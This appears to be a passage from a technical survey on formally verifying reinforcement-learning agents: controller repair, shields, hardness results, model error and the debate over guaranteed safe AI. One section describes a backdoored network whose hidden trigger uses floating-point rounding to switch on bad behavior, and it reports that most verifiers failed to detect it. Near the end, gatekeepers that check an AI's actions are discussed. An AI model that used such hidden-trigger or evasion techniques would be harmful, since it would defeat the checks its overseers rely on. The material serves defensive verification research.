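(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)],

where X is the total reward, E is the average over games and β is a negative number. This measure is close to the average when β is near zero, and it penalizes variation more heavily as β becomes more negative. For example, suppose one agent always earns 9 points, while another earns 10 points in 90% of games and nothing in the rest. Both average 9 points. With β = −0.4, the first agent still scores 9 but the second scores only about 5.4.

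Li, Panda and Xiang tested agents on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a task of deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine. Agents trained to avoid risk usually had better guarantees than those trained on the average reward, particularly against larger attacks, but too much caution made the guarantees worse. On Lunar Lander, the guarantees improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then declined at −0.8.

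The repair task suggests why moderate caution helps. A cautious agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so it is more likely to make the same decision if it misjudges the machine's condition. An overcautious agent repairs the machine too often.

These guarantees hold with 99% confidence if the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues had proved that this is the worst case for their own bound, but Li, Panda and Xiang assume it.

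In practice, adding noise still lowers an agent's performance. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) notes that the average reward a noisy agent can guarantee is far below its average reward without noise, and proposes a training method to raise the guarantee. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem for teams of agents that plan routes. With noise of σ = 0.10, the best certified change to an observation averaged 0.207, but the noise reduced the success rate to about 65% even without an attack. The researchers therefore chose to deploy the policy without noise, so the certificate does not apply to it.

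## Repairing or overriding an agent that fails verification

Bastani and colleagues repaired their decision tree for toy Pong by hand. For larger policies, researchers have written programs that either change the policy until it passes verification or leave it unchanged and override its unsafe actions during play.

### Why the last move is often too late

Forbidding the action that led straight into a losing state doesn't repair the agent if it already had no way to avoid losing. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time.

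Their cruise-control task shows how early the fatal decision can come. The agent drives behind another car and chooses its acceleration ten times per second. Full braking lowers the speed at which it closes in by 100 meters per second every second, about ten times what real brakes can do. With a gap of *p* meters and a closing speed of *v* meters per second, the agent can avoid a crash exactly when

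*p* > *v*² / 200.

Suppose the gap is 11 meters, the closing speed is 40 and the agent fails to brake for one step. The table shows what happens if it then brakes as hard as it can.

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s (agent does not brake) | 11 m | 40 m/s | 8 m |
| 0.1 s | 7 m | 40 m/s | 8 m |
| 0.2 s | 3.5 m | 30 m/s | 4.5 m |
| 0.3 s | 1 m | 20 m/s | 2 m |

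At 0.3 seconds, every available action leads to the crash before the next decision, so forbidding one of them does not prevent it. The repair has to change the decision three steps earlier.

### Why retraining can bring new failures

Developers can also train the policy further on its failures. But training adjusts coefficients that affect the policy's actions in many states, so correcting one failure may create another.

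Kresse and colleagues trained a cruise-control network for another 200,000 steps, as long as its original training, with a reward based on the smallest gap so far. They did this five times and tested each run at ten points. The reward fell sharply in some runs. At every test point, the network still crashed from some starting states where braking could have prevented a crash.

Retraining worked better when the researchers supplied the exact formula for the states where a loss is unavoidable. They verified each agent, retrained it on its failures, and repeated this until it passed. However, this changed the output of one type of controller in 97% of states on average, and the output of ordinary networks in 48%.

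### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and colleagues' own method, ReachECO, leaves most of the policy untouched. It applies to policies that divide the states into a finite grid of cells and take a single action throughout each cell. The researchers used Differentiable Weightless Controllers, the logic circuits that Kresse and Lampert had earlier trained on robot tasks. Such a circuit works in four stages:

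1. It compares each input with a list of thresholds, which gives a row of bits showing the interval that contains the input.
2. Layers of small lookup tables process these bits. Each table takes six bits and returns one, so it has to store only 64 bits.
3. The circuit counts the ones in the output of the last layer.
4. A final table converts this count into an action.

Developers can train the controller by gradient descent, like an ordinary neural network, and then run it as a circuit without loss of accuracy. As with a decision tree, a verifier doesn't need to approximate the policy. The cruise-control version has 81 thresholds for each of its two inputs, which divide the input space into 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells. A controller with four inputs and 161 thresholds for each has almost 690 million cells, far too many for a person to inspect.

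### How ReachECO finds the decision to change

The program alternates between following the agent forward and searching backward from any failure:

1. It starts with boxes of permitted starting states, each inside a single cell. For each box, it calculates a new box that encloses every state the system could be in at the next decision, and it also encloses the states in between. It splits the new box along the borders of the cells and continues with the pieces.
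2. A box fails if the action in its cell could lead to a losing state, or to a state that the program already knows to be doomed.
3. For each failing box, the program looks for another action that avoids this.
4. If there is none, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for a different action there. This action must leave the agent a safe choice at the following step too, whichever of the possible boxes it ends up in. If that fails, the program goes back another step and looks one step further ahead.
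5. When every failure has at least one solution, a constraint solver picks one action for each cell so that all the solutions hold together. It prefers actions close to the original ones. If two solutions need different actions in the same cell, the program searches further back.
6. The program changes the actions in the affected cells and returns to the forward calculation, starting from the earliest step that the change could influence.

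If all the newest boxes lie inside the previous step's boxes, the repaired agent is safe for unlimited play. Otherwise the program continues to a chosen horizon. If it goes back to the starting states without finding a solution, it reports "unknown".

The agent in the five-column ball game that stays still for the first move of every fall from height 4 can be repaired by treating each state as its own box. With the ball in column 1 and the paddle in column 5, the forward calculation finds a miss. No action can prevent it with one, two or three moves left, but a step to the left prevents it with four moves left. The repair changes this decision and its mirror image, and leaves the other 98 states with the ball in the air unchanged. The agent still wastes its first move from every other start, because doing so does not cause a miss there.

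In a logic circuit, the repair is a small additional circuit. It uses the existing threshold bits to detect the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the count from stage 3. In every other cell it adds zero, so the original action stays the same. The two circuits run in parallel, and the repair adds no delay.

### Soundness, termination and completeness

Kresse and colleagues proved three results about the procedure.

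The program is sound. If it returns a policy, no run from the permitted starts reaches a losing state within the stated horizon, because the program has verified every step with the final policy.

A repair loop that rules out each policy that fails verification always terminates if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite, because there are then only finitely many policies to rule out. Retraining on counterexamples may go on forever.

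The program is also complete in a limited sense. If some choice of one action per cell is safe, and the boxes are tight enough to show it, the program will find a safe policy by trying every available action. If the boxes are too loose, it may report "unknown" even though a safe policy exists. Trying every action takes too long in practice, so the experiments used a short list of actions, in some cases only full braking. Completeness then covers only repairs that use actions on the list. Termination and completeness also assume that the constraint solver never runs out of time.

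### Results on three tasks

ReachECO produced a proof for all nine controllers in the main experiments, one of which needed no repair.

| Task | State variables | Controllers proved safe | Cells changed | Time | Average reward before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | 5 of 5 | 91 on average | 2 s on average | 2,434 and 3,861 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 3 of 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15, 23 and 65 min | 3.07 and 3.07; 2.99 and 2.99; 3.00 and 3.06 |
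| Car avoiding obstacles | 4 | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 s | Not reported |

The cruise-control repairs changed the action in about 8% of states, mostly those close to states where failure is unavoidable. In docking, even 3,309 cells are less than 0.001% of the grid.

Repair did not lower any of the reported rewards. The cruise-control agents had crashed in 12% to 33% of test runs before repair, with a penalty of 2,000 points per crash, so preventing crashes offset any reward lost to the repair. In a task where the risky action earns more than the safe one, repair would presumably lower the reward.

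The docking proofs cover starting positions 70 to 120 meters from the target in each direction, compared with the 11 meters that Mandal and colleagues reached. In a 2025 verification contest, no entrant could prove a controller safe from every starting position in a smaller region. But the contest used an ordinary neural network, which is harder to verify than a controller with one action per cell.

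Before the repair, the obstacle-avoiding car had no collisions in 1,000 test runs, but the forward calculation found a possible collision at the third step. Some of the 39 cells that the repair changed lie where the test runs almost never went. These cells may contain rare real failures, or the boxes used in the calculation may have been too loose. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which, so some of the changes may have been necessary for the proof but not for safety.

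Knowing the doomed states in advance makes verification and repair much faster. For cruise-control starts with gaps of up to 30 meters, the program averaged 163 seconds without recording doomed states, 29 seconds when it recorded the ones it found, and 3 seconds when it had the exact formula for them. For gaps of up to 100 meters, it sometimes had to look 11 or more steps ahead. It could then succeed only with the formula, as in the table, or by considering full braking as the only alternative. The full-braking method took 19 seconds and changed 153 cells. Kresse and colleagues regard systems with more state variables as the most important remaining challenge.

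### Shields that act during play

A shield is a program that runs alongside the agent and prevents unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on other kinds of software. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or checks the action it has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

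To build the shield, a program finds the doomed states by working backward. The shield then permits exactly the actions that keep the agent out of those states, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield does not let the agent open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 liters, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters. Within these limits, the agent can learn to save energy. The shield's model omits the heater's energy use, so it needs only 602 states.

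A proof that a shielded agent never loses covers the agent and the shield together, so it provides no evidence that the agent has learned to play. In the height-4 ball game, even an agent that moves at random would never lose if a shield kept the ball within reach.

The shield usually has to stay on after training. If it replaces an unsafe action and the agent receives the reward for the replacement, training doesn't discourage the agent from proposing the unsafe action again. Alshiekh and colleagues also considered punishing the agent for such proposals, but punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making them.

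### The price of a shield

A shield can help an agent learn. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, describes a demonstration in which a simulated drone delivers packages while a second drone tries to collide with it. The shielded agent never had a collision and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

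In a second demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly the long way around a building, which lowered its final reward. Shields that tolerated a risk of 3% or 5% within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and agents with these shields earned more reward than the agent without a shield.

A shield that allows some risk can let the total risk exceed its limit. Suppose that the limit is a 10% chance of disaster over four steps, that a risky action has an 8% chance of disaster, and that a safe alternative is always available. The shield permits the risky action because the agent could play safely afterward. But it repeats this check at each step without counting earlier risks, so the agent may take the risky action all four times, with a total risk of 28%. The review describes shields that keep track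 of risks already taken, but these are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious.

Every shield of this kind needs a model of the environment's safety-relevant behavior before training begins. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* builds this model automatically for small grid games, but someone has to write it for most other tasks.

### A verified program behind the network

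When positions and speeds vary continuously, the doomed states can be too hard to compute. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoided computing them by using a simple backup policy. They imitated a trained network with a short program, much as Bastani and colleagues had done with a tree, and used a barrier certificate to prove that the program keeps the system within a certain safe region. For a pendulum, the program was a single formula that set the force to −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. If one formula could not cover all the starting states, they divided the states among several formulas.

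As with the toy Pong tree, the proof covers only the copy, so Zhu and colleagues run that program alongside the network. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If the predicted state is inside the region, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield uses the program's action, which is certain to keep the system inside.

The tests covered 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. Without the shield, the network failed at least once on eight tasks, and the shield prevented all of these failures. The table shows four of these eight tasks. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system needed to settle, so lower is better.

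| Task | Failures without shield | Interventions by the shield | Extra computing time | Steps, network with shield | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| CartPole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The program alone would have been just as safe, but the network did the job faster on every task. On CartPole, the shield intervened in fewer than one in 2,000 decisions, so the network still chose nearly all the actions. The oscillator had the most interventions, and about a quarter of them were unnecessary. The shield can intervene unnecessarily when the system leaves the proven region, because that region may exclude states from which the system could have recovered.

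These proofs hold for simplified dynamics. Zhu and colleagues replaced some of the equations with polynomials and assumed that the rate of change stays constant during each 0.01-second step.

### Updating the shield during training

Zhu and colleagues built their shield after training, so it could not prevent accidents while the network was learning. A shield built before training can, but it may be too cautious for the behavior the network later discovers. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, therefore update the shield as training proceeds. Their method, REVEL, starts with a handmade safe policy and repeats three steps:

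1. A network learns to imitate the current safe policy.
2. The network trains for higher reward, while the safe policy takes over whenever the network's action could leave the proven region.
3. A program fits a new safe policy to the behavior of this combination, and a verifier proves it safe.

The verifier only has to analyze safe policies made of linear pieces, not the network. Anderson and colleagues report that the best verifiers of the time could not check even one of their networks within half an hour.

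On four of ten tasks, REVEL outperformed a version that kept the original shield throughout. Two standard training methods without shields, one of them designed for safe learning, each broke the safety rules on eight of the ten tasks. REVEL's main drawback was computing time. On eight tasks, updating the shield took an average of 87% of the training time. The researchers also had to write a worst-case model of each environment by hand, and their safety rules covered only a limited number of steps.

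### Learning the shield from data

Recent work tries to avoid using a handwritten model, but the guarantee then depends on what the system has learned. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of how risky each action is if a backup policy takes over afterward. Its safety guarantee during training depends on the accuracy of that estimate, which may be poor early on. Its main theory covers environments without chance events.

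*RECREG* (2026) also trains a backup policy to make safety as likely as possible. It can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from experience and check a limited number of steps ahead, which gives a statistical guarantee. Alternatively, it can estimate the danger directly, without a model of the environment. That estimate provably converges with enough experience, but this is a weaker result than a proof that the agent is safe now.

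### What each proof covers and what it preserves

The methods that start from a known model differ in which policy the proof describes and how much of the learned behavior survives.

| Method | What the proof covers | What remains of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining until verification succeeds | The retrained policy, from the chosen starts | Possibly very little, since any action may change |
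| ReachECO | The patched policy, from the chosen starts | Every action outside the patched cells |
| Shield | Any agent combined with the shield, from any state in the proven region | Every action that the shield permits |
| Verified program alone | The program, from its proven region | Only what the program manages to imitate |

A patched policy needs no model or safety check during play, but its proof applies only to that exact policy, so any further training invalidates it. A shield needs access to the current state and must finish its check before every move, but it works with any agent, and its proof still holds after the agent is retrained.

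A shield is also easier to replace than a network when the environment changes. Zhu and colleagues trained a larger network on CartPole, then lengthened the pole by 15 centimeters, and the network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. They built a new shield in about four minutes, whereas training such a network took at least 25 minutes. The new shield prevented all three failures and intervened only eight times.

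## Why certificates are hard to obtain in richer environments

In the toy Pong proof, the state is five numbers, the physics fit into a short formula, the policy has no memory, there are no other players, and losing can be defined in one line. Most environments lack several of these features, and each missing one makes a certificate weaker or harder to obtain.

### Too many states to list

In the five-column game, a program can check every state. When quantities vary continuously, it can divide each one into intervals and check the resulting cells. Dividing each of toy Pong's five variables into 100 intervals gives 100⁵ cells, or ten billion. A program that checks a million cells per second would finish in under three hours. The three-dimensional drone that Wu and colleagues studied has 12 variables, so the same division gives 10²⁴ cells, which would take the same program about 32 billion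 years.

Bastani and colleagues avoided a grid by describing whole regions with linear inequalities, and most verifiers do something similar. The computation required then depends on the number of regions and how loose the enclosures become, and these problems also tend to get worse with more variables. Wu and colleagues could prove a horizon of 80 steps with three variables but only 15 for the drone, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

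### What the hardness results rule out

Even a single decision can be hard to check. Marzari and colleagues note that, for a network of on-off units (a ReLU network), it is NP-hard to decide whether any input in a given range makes the network choose a forbidden action. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", such as the solution to a logical puzzle. On-off units can represent logical rules, so someone can build a network that picks the forbidden action exactly when its input solves a given puzzle. A fast method for checking all networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

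This result is about the worst case. A network trained to catch a ball may be much easier to check than one built to encode a puzzle, and verifiers can check many small trained networks in seconds. Developers can also choose policies that are easy to check, such as small decision trees.

Any input that leads to the forbidden action is a short proof that a network is unsafe. But if the complexity classes NP and co-NP differ, as most experts believe, then some safe networks have only extremely long proofs of safety, which a better verifier could not shorten.

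Measuring how many inputs lead to a forbidden action is harder still. Marzari and colleagues describe this as #P-hard, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. The result rules out a fast method that counts exactly for every network, but it doesn't rule out a good estimate. If 200 of 10,000 random inputs lead to the forbidden action, the true share is probably close to 2%. An estimate cannot show that no input leads to the forbidden action.

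Marzari and colleagues compare three approximate methods on this task. The table shows how much of the unsafe region each one found and how long it took.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
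| Dubins rejoin (formation flying) | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP had an approximation error of zero, while the other two had errors of up to 0.5%. All three missed between a tenth and a quarter of the unsafe region. Their results can help a developer decide where to retrain a policy, but they don't show that the rest of the input space is safe.

These figures are for single decisions. Multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of modeling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements that extend over time. Researchers therefore choose their own tasks, starting sets and time limits, so it is hard to tell whether a proof covers a longer horizon because the method is better or because the problem is easier.

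### When no program can always answer

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes, like a ball that flies and bounces. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, so no program, however long it runs, can correctly determine for every such system whether the system ever reaches a losing state.

This is because some of these systems can imitate a computer. A number with unlimited digits can store unlimited data, and simple linear rules can read it. Suppose *x* is 0.d₁d₂d₃… in decimal form. The interval containing *x* determines d₁, and replacing *x* with 10*x* − d₁ removes it. With a few such rules, a system can run any program, and its designer can make it lose exactly when the program stops. A perfect verifier could then determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved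 impossible in 1936.

Proofs with a fixed horizon avoid this problem if the policy and the dynamics are piecewise linear. Hosseini and colleagues proved that a program can always settle such claims, even for several agents with memory, but that no program can settle every claim about unlimited play. The 40-step check for toy Pong has a fixed horizon, and a separate argument about the ball's return extends it to endless play. A verifier can still prove many claims about unlimited play if it is allowed to answer "unknown" or run forever on others.

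A general impossibility result leaves open whether a particular system can be proved safe, especially one designed for verification. People sometimes draw a broader conclusion from such results. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can show a superintelligent AI to be safe, because it could run any program and no method can establish the safety of every program. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk point out that a similar argument would make all programs unpredictable, yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

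### When the model may be wrong

In toy Pong, the equations define the game, so the only risk is a mistake in writing them down. A model of a physical system can also be inaccurate. Wu and colleagues, for example, approximated the motion of their cars and drones with neural networks and proved safety for those networks. The proofs carry over to real vehicles only if the approximation is good enough, which requires separate evidence.

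A model can predict almost every step correctly and still support a false guarantee. Suppose that in the five-column game with drop height 4, the ball drifts into a neighboring column on its last step in one fall out of 250. Each fall has four steps, so a model that omits the drift predicts 99.9% of steps correctly. In that model, the chasing agent provably never loses. In the actual game, it misses the ball every time the drift occurs, and over 250 falls it has a 63% chance of at least one miss. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Errors can enter through observations, memory, dynamics or planning, and can persist when the model is updated.

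If researchers can limit how often the model is wrong, they can adjust the guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably stays safe for *n* steps in the model then stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this guarantee is 96% for 40 steps but only 37% for 1,000, and it approaches zero for unlimited play. The limit ε also has to be established, for example by testing. Even if a model predicts 10,000 independent test steps correctly, its error rate could still plausibly be 0.03%, which gives a guarantee of only 74% for 1,000 steps. The formula treats every model error as a loss, so the real risk may be much smaller.

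Researchers can also make the model cautious. Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal with Dalrymple and colleagues, explains this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). For example, researchers can model a temperature as staying below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. If the model allows everything that could really happen, a proof about the model also holds in reality.

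A cautious model may allow so much that no agent can be proved to succeed. Suppose the model of the five-column game lets the ball drift by one column at any step. No agent can then guarantee a catch, because the ball may drift after the agent has chosen its last move. A paddle three columns wide restores the guarantee, since the chasing agent always ends up within one column of the ball. As with the longer paddle in toy Pong, the designer gets the proof by giving the equipment a larger margin for error.

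A more recent proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), calls for agents that learn a model and measure its error as they go, so that a verifier can take the error into account. It cites earlier work that achieved parts of this, but is itself a research agenda, not a finished system.

### Defining a ball in pixels

The decision tree for toy Pong receives the ball's position as a number, but an agent that plays from a camera receives only an image. Even at 84 × 84 pixels in black and white, there are 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10²¹²⁴. To prove anything about how the agent responds to a ball, someone has to specify which of these images show a ball and where it is.

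Letting every pixel vary by the same small amount around one example image does not solve the problem. Suppose the screen is black (0) except for a white ball (1). When the ball moves by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. A range that includes both images must therefore let every pixel change by 1, so it includes every possible image. Even a range that allows a change of only 0.5, which is too small to include the moved ball, includes a uniformly gray screen with no ball.

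In a video game, the program that draws the screen could provide the missing definition. It turns each state into an image, so a verifier could treat the drawing program and the network as one larger policy that receives the state directly. A real camera has no such exact program, and its images also depend on lighting, dirt on the lens and the background.

Dalrymple and colleagues also mention letting a second neural network define the concept. The formula would then refer to "a ball at this position according to the detector". The proof can be valid, but the guarantee covers only the detector's output, and the evidence that the detector recognizes real balls comes from testing. A detector that makes no errors in 3,000 independent tests could still have an error rate of 0.1%, and an agent may use it thousands of times in a game.

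### Memory and other agents

The toy Pong tree also receives the ball's velocity. A single image doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, so an agent that sees only images needs memory of earlier ones, and the proof has to cover that memory too.

Hosseini and colleagues give a small example of how quickly a rough calculation can go wrong. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and updates its memory *z* at every step:

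*z* ← max(0, *z* + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂)).

The memory starts at zero and stays there, because max(0, x₂ − x₁) is never larger than x₁ + x₂. A program that tracks a separate range for each term finds only that the first is at most 1 and the second may be 0, so its upper bound on the memory grows by 1 per step, reaching 3 after three steps. The exact method finds that the memory stays at zero, but it takes much more computation.

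Marzari and colleagues describe the same problem for trained agents. An over-approximation may include memory states that no real history could produce, so the verifier may report failures that can't happen. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, add a further difficulty because they process histories of varying length. Some of their calculations also don't divide into linear pieces, so methods that rely on such pieces don't apply directly.

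Adding other agents multiplies the number of possible states. It can also make an agent's decision unsafe when the same decision would be safe if the agent were alone. Suppose two paddles guard a wide screen, and each leaves balls near the middle to the other. Each decision makes sense if the other paddle moves, but when neither moves, they miss the ball. Marzari and colleagues suggest checking the members of a team separately, which is much faster, but they leave open when this guarantees that the whole team is safe.

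In a board game, a proof can cover every legal move by an opponent. In traffic, allowing for everything other drivers could do would usually make safety impossible, because a car surrounded by others cannot avoid a driver determined to hit it. The model therefore has to limit what other drivers may do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviors and proving safety for all of them, but the guarantee fails if someone acts outside the set.

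### Writing down what counts as losing

One condition is enough to define a loss in Toy Pong, but the requirements for a robot in a building are longer and easier to get wrong. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must keep visiting two offices, visit the break room at least once and never enter the conference room while it is busy. The paper expresses these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "always" and "eventually".

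The printed formula for the conference room lacks a pair of brackets. It should be

*always (busy ⇒ not in the room)*,

but by the usual conventions, the formula as printed means

*(always busy) ⇒ not in the room*.

The second version only requires that if the room is busy at every moment, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot that starts in the storage room satisfies this condition even if it later walks in on a meeting. The text beside the formula makes the intended meaning clear, but a verifier would check the formula.

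A correct formula can also omit something important. The CartPole proofs by Bacci and colleagues show that the pole stays upright, but they don't rule out the cart rolling off the track. This omission is easy to notice because the standard game has only two ways to lose, but in an open-ended task, it may be that nobody knows all the ways to fail.

Some requirements also have no agreed definition. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm may depend on many facts about the person and the world, so the formula would need a very detailed model of both. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to identify a network's beliefs. People also disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

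Dalrymple and colleagues respond by ranking specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 3 covers handwritten rules for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions, which engineers already write routinely. Level 7 is a complete description of what people want in every situation. Toy Pong needs only level 3, and every proof about a trained agent in the preceding sections uses a specification at a similar level.

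### Proofs about exact numbers

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers usually use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Because the computer rounds results to fit, the order of additions can affect the answer. In the common 64-bit format, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. Evaluating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

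Such differences can invalidate a verifier's result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a trained network that a verifier had certified as robust around certain inputs, and found nearby inputs that changed the network's answer when it ran on a real computer.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that someone can exploit this problem. They took a network that recognizes handwritten digits and added a unit that performs a sum like the one above. The result depends on the number format or the order of additions, so the unit can use it to detect what kind of computer the network is running on and switch on hidden behavior. One of their networks recognized 98.11% of digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

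They tested whether verifiers would notice the hidden behavior. The ten setups included three versions of β-CROWN, a component of the α,β-CROWN verifier.

| What triggers the hidden behavior | Setups that detected it |
|---|---|
| Number format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

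Szász and colleagues tried four versions in eight computing environments. The hardest version never switched on, but each of the other three did in at least one environment. The researchers also proved that the usual ways of bounding a network's output cannot guarantee a correct result if the order of additions is unknown. This order often varies in practice because graphics processors perform many additions at once.

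A normally trained network is very unlikely to contain such a trigger, so these results matter most when a developer receives a network from someone untrustworthy. Without sabotage, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when a proof has almost no margin. The toy Pong tree is less exposed to rounding errors than a network because it compares numbers with thresholds instead of adding up long sums.

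Verification can also account for the arithmetic. Szász and colleagues note that bounds are reliable if the computer always adds in a known order and the verifier follows the same order and rounding rules. Fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places, are another option because their rounding errors are easier to limit. The logic circuits that Kresse and colleagues repaired need no floating-point multiplication, so the hardware can run exactly the controller that the verifier checked. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is an attempt to certify networks under the arithmetic computers actually use.

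### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose extending guarantees of this kind to the most capable AI systems. Each guarantee, which could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, would require a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The toy Pong proof has the same three parts: the equations of motion, the condition for a miss and Z3.

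One argument is that testing alone cannot support high confidence in an AI system, because testers may miss serious failures and the world changes after the tests. The analogy is to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs require complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not provide. Dickson adds that even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology,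 since scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, answered both critics. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that developers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems for verification from the start. For DNA, the plan is that a safety board would list the permitted sequences. The proof would only have to show that a synthesis machine makes nothing else, not that a sequence is harmless.

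This reply makes the proof far easier, but it leaves the biological part of the problem to the board's judgment and limits the machine to already approved sequences. Another commenter on Dickson's post points out that few harms fit this pattern. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect, including bugs that nobody has found.

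Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

The last argument is weaker than the other two. A planner only needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses, and it can choose one whose results are easy to predict, but a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong. KataGo could plan well enough to beat the best human players, yet its evaluation missed the ring attack until it was too late.

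In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. The critic also objects that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Another commenter replies that the proposal was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British government research agency, was funding projects to test it. Ammann says that the approach is worth serious investment but will not solve every AI risk.

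Omohundro concedes that direct verification is unlikely to be practical for large transformers. The alternative is a gatekeeper, a program that stands between the AI and the world. The AI must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is correct. This works much like a shield, except that the AI supplies the proof. It avoids analyzing a huge network, but the gatekeeper still needs a model and a specification. One commenter asks how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology, which the gatekeeper would need to stop an AI from manipulating people.

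The results so far fit the critics' distinction between closed and open settings. Researchers have proved that trained agents are safe in small games, simulated vehicles and a few larger systems with special structure. No one appears to have published a comparable proof for an agent in an open-ended environment.

### What AI-written proofs can change

In the reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI systems have since gone further and solved open research problems, often with proofs that a computer can check. This could make certificates much easier to obtain, and a developer who checks an AI's invariant does not have to trust the AI. The hardness results still apply, because even a better prover cannot find a short proof if none exists.

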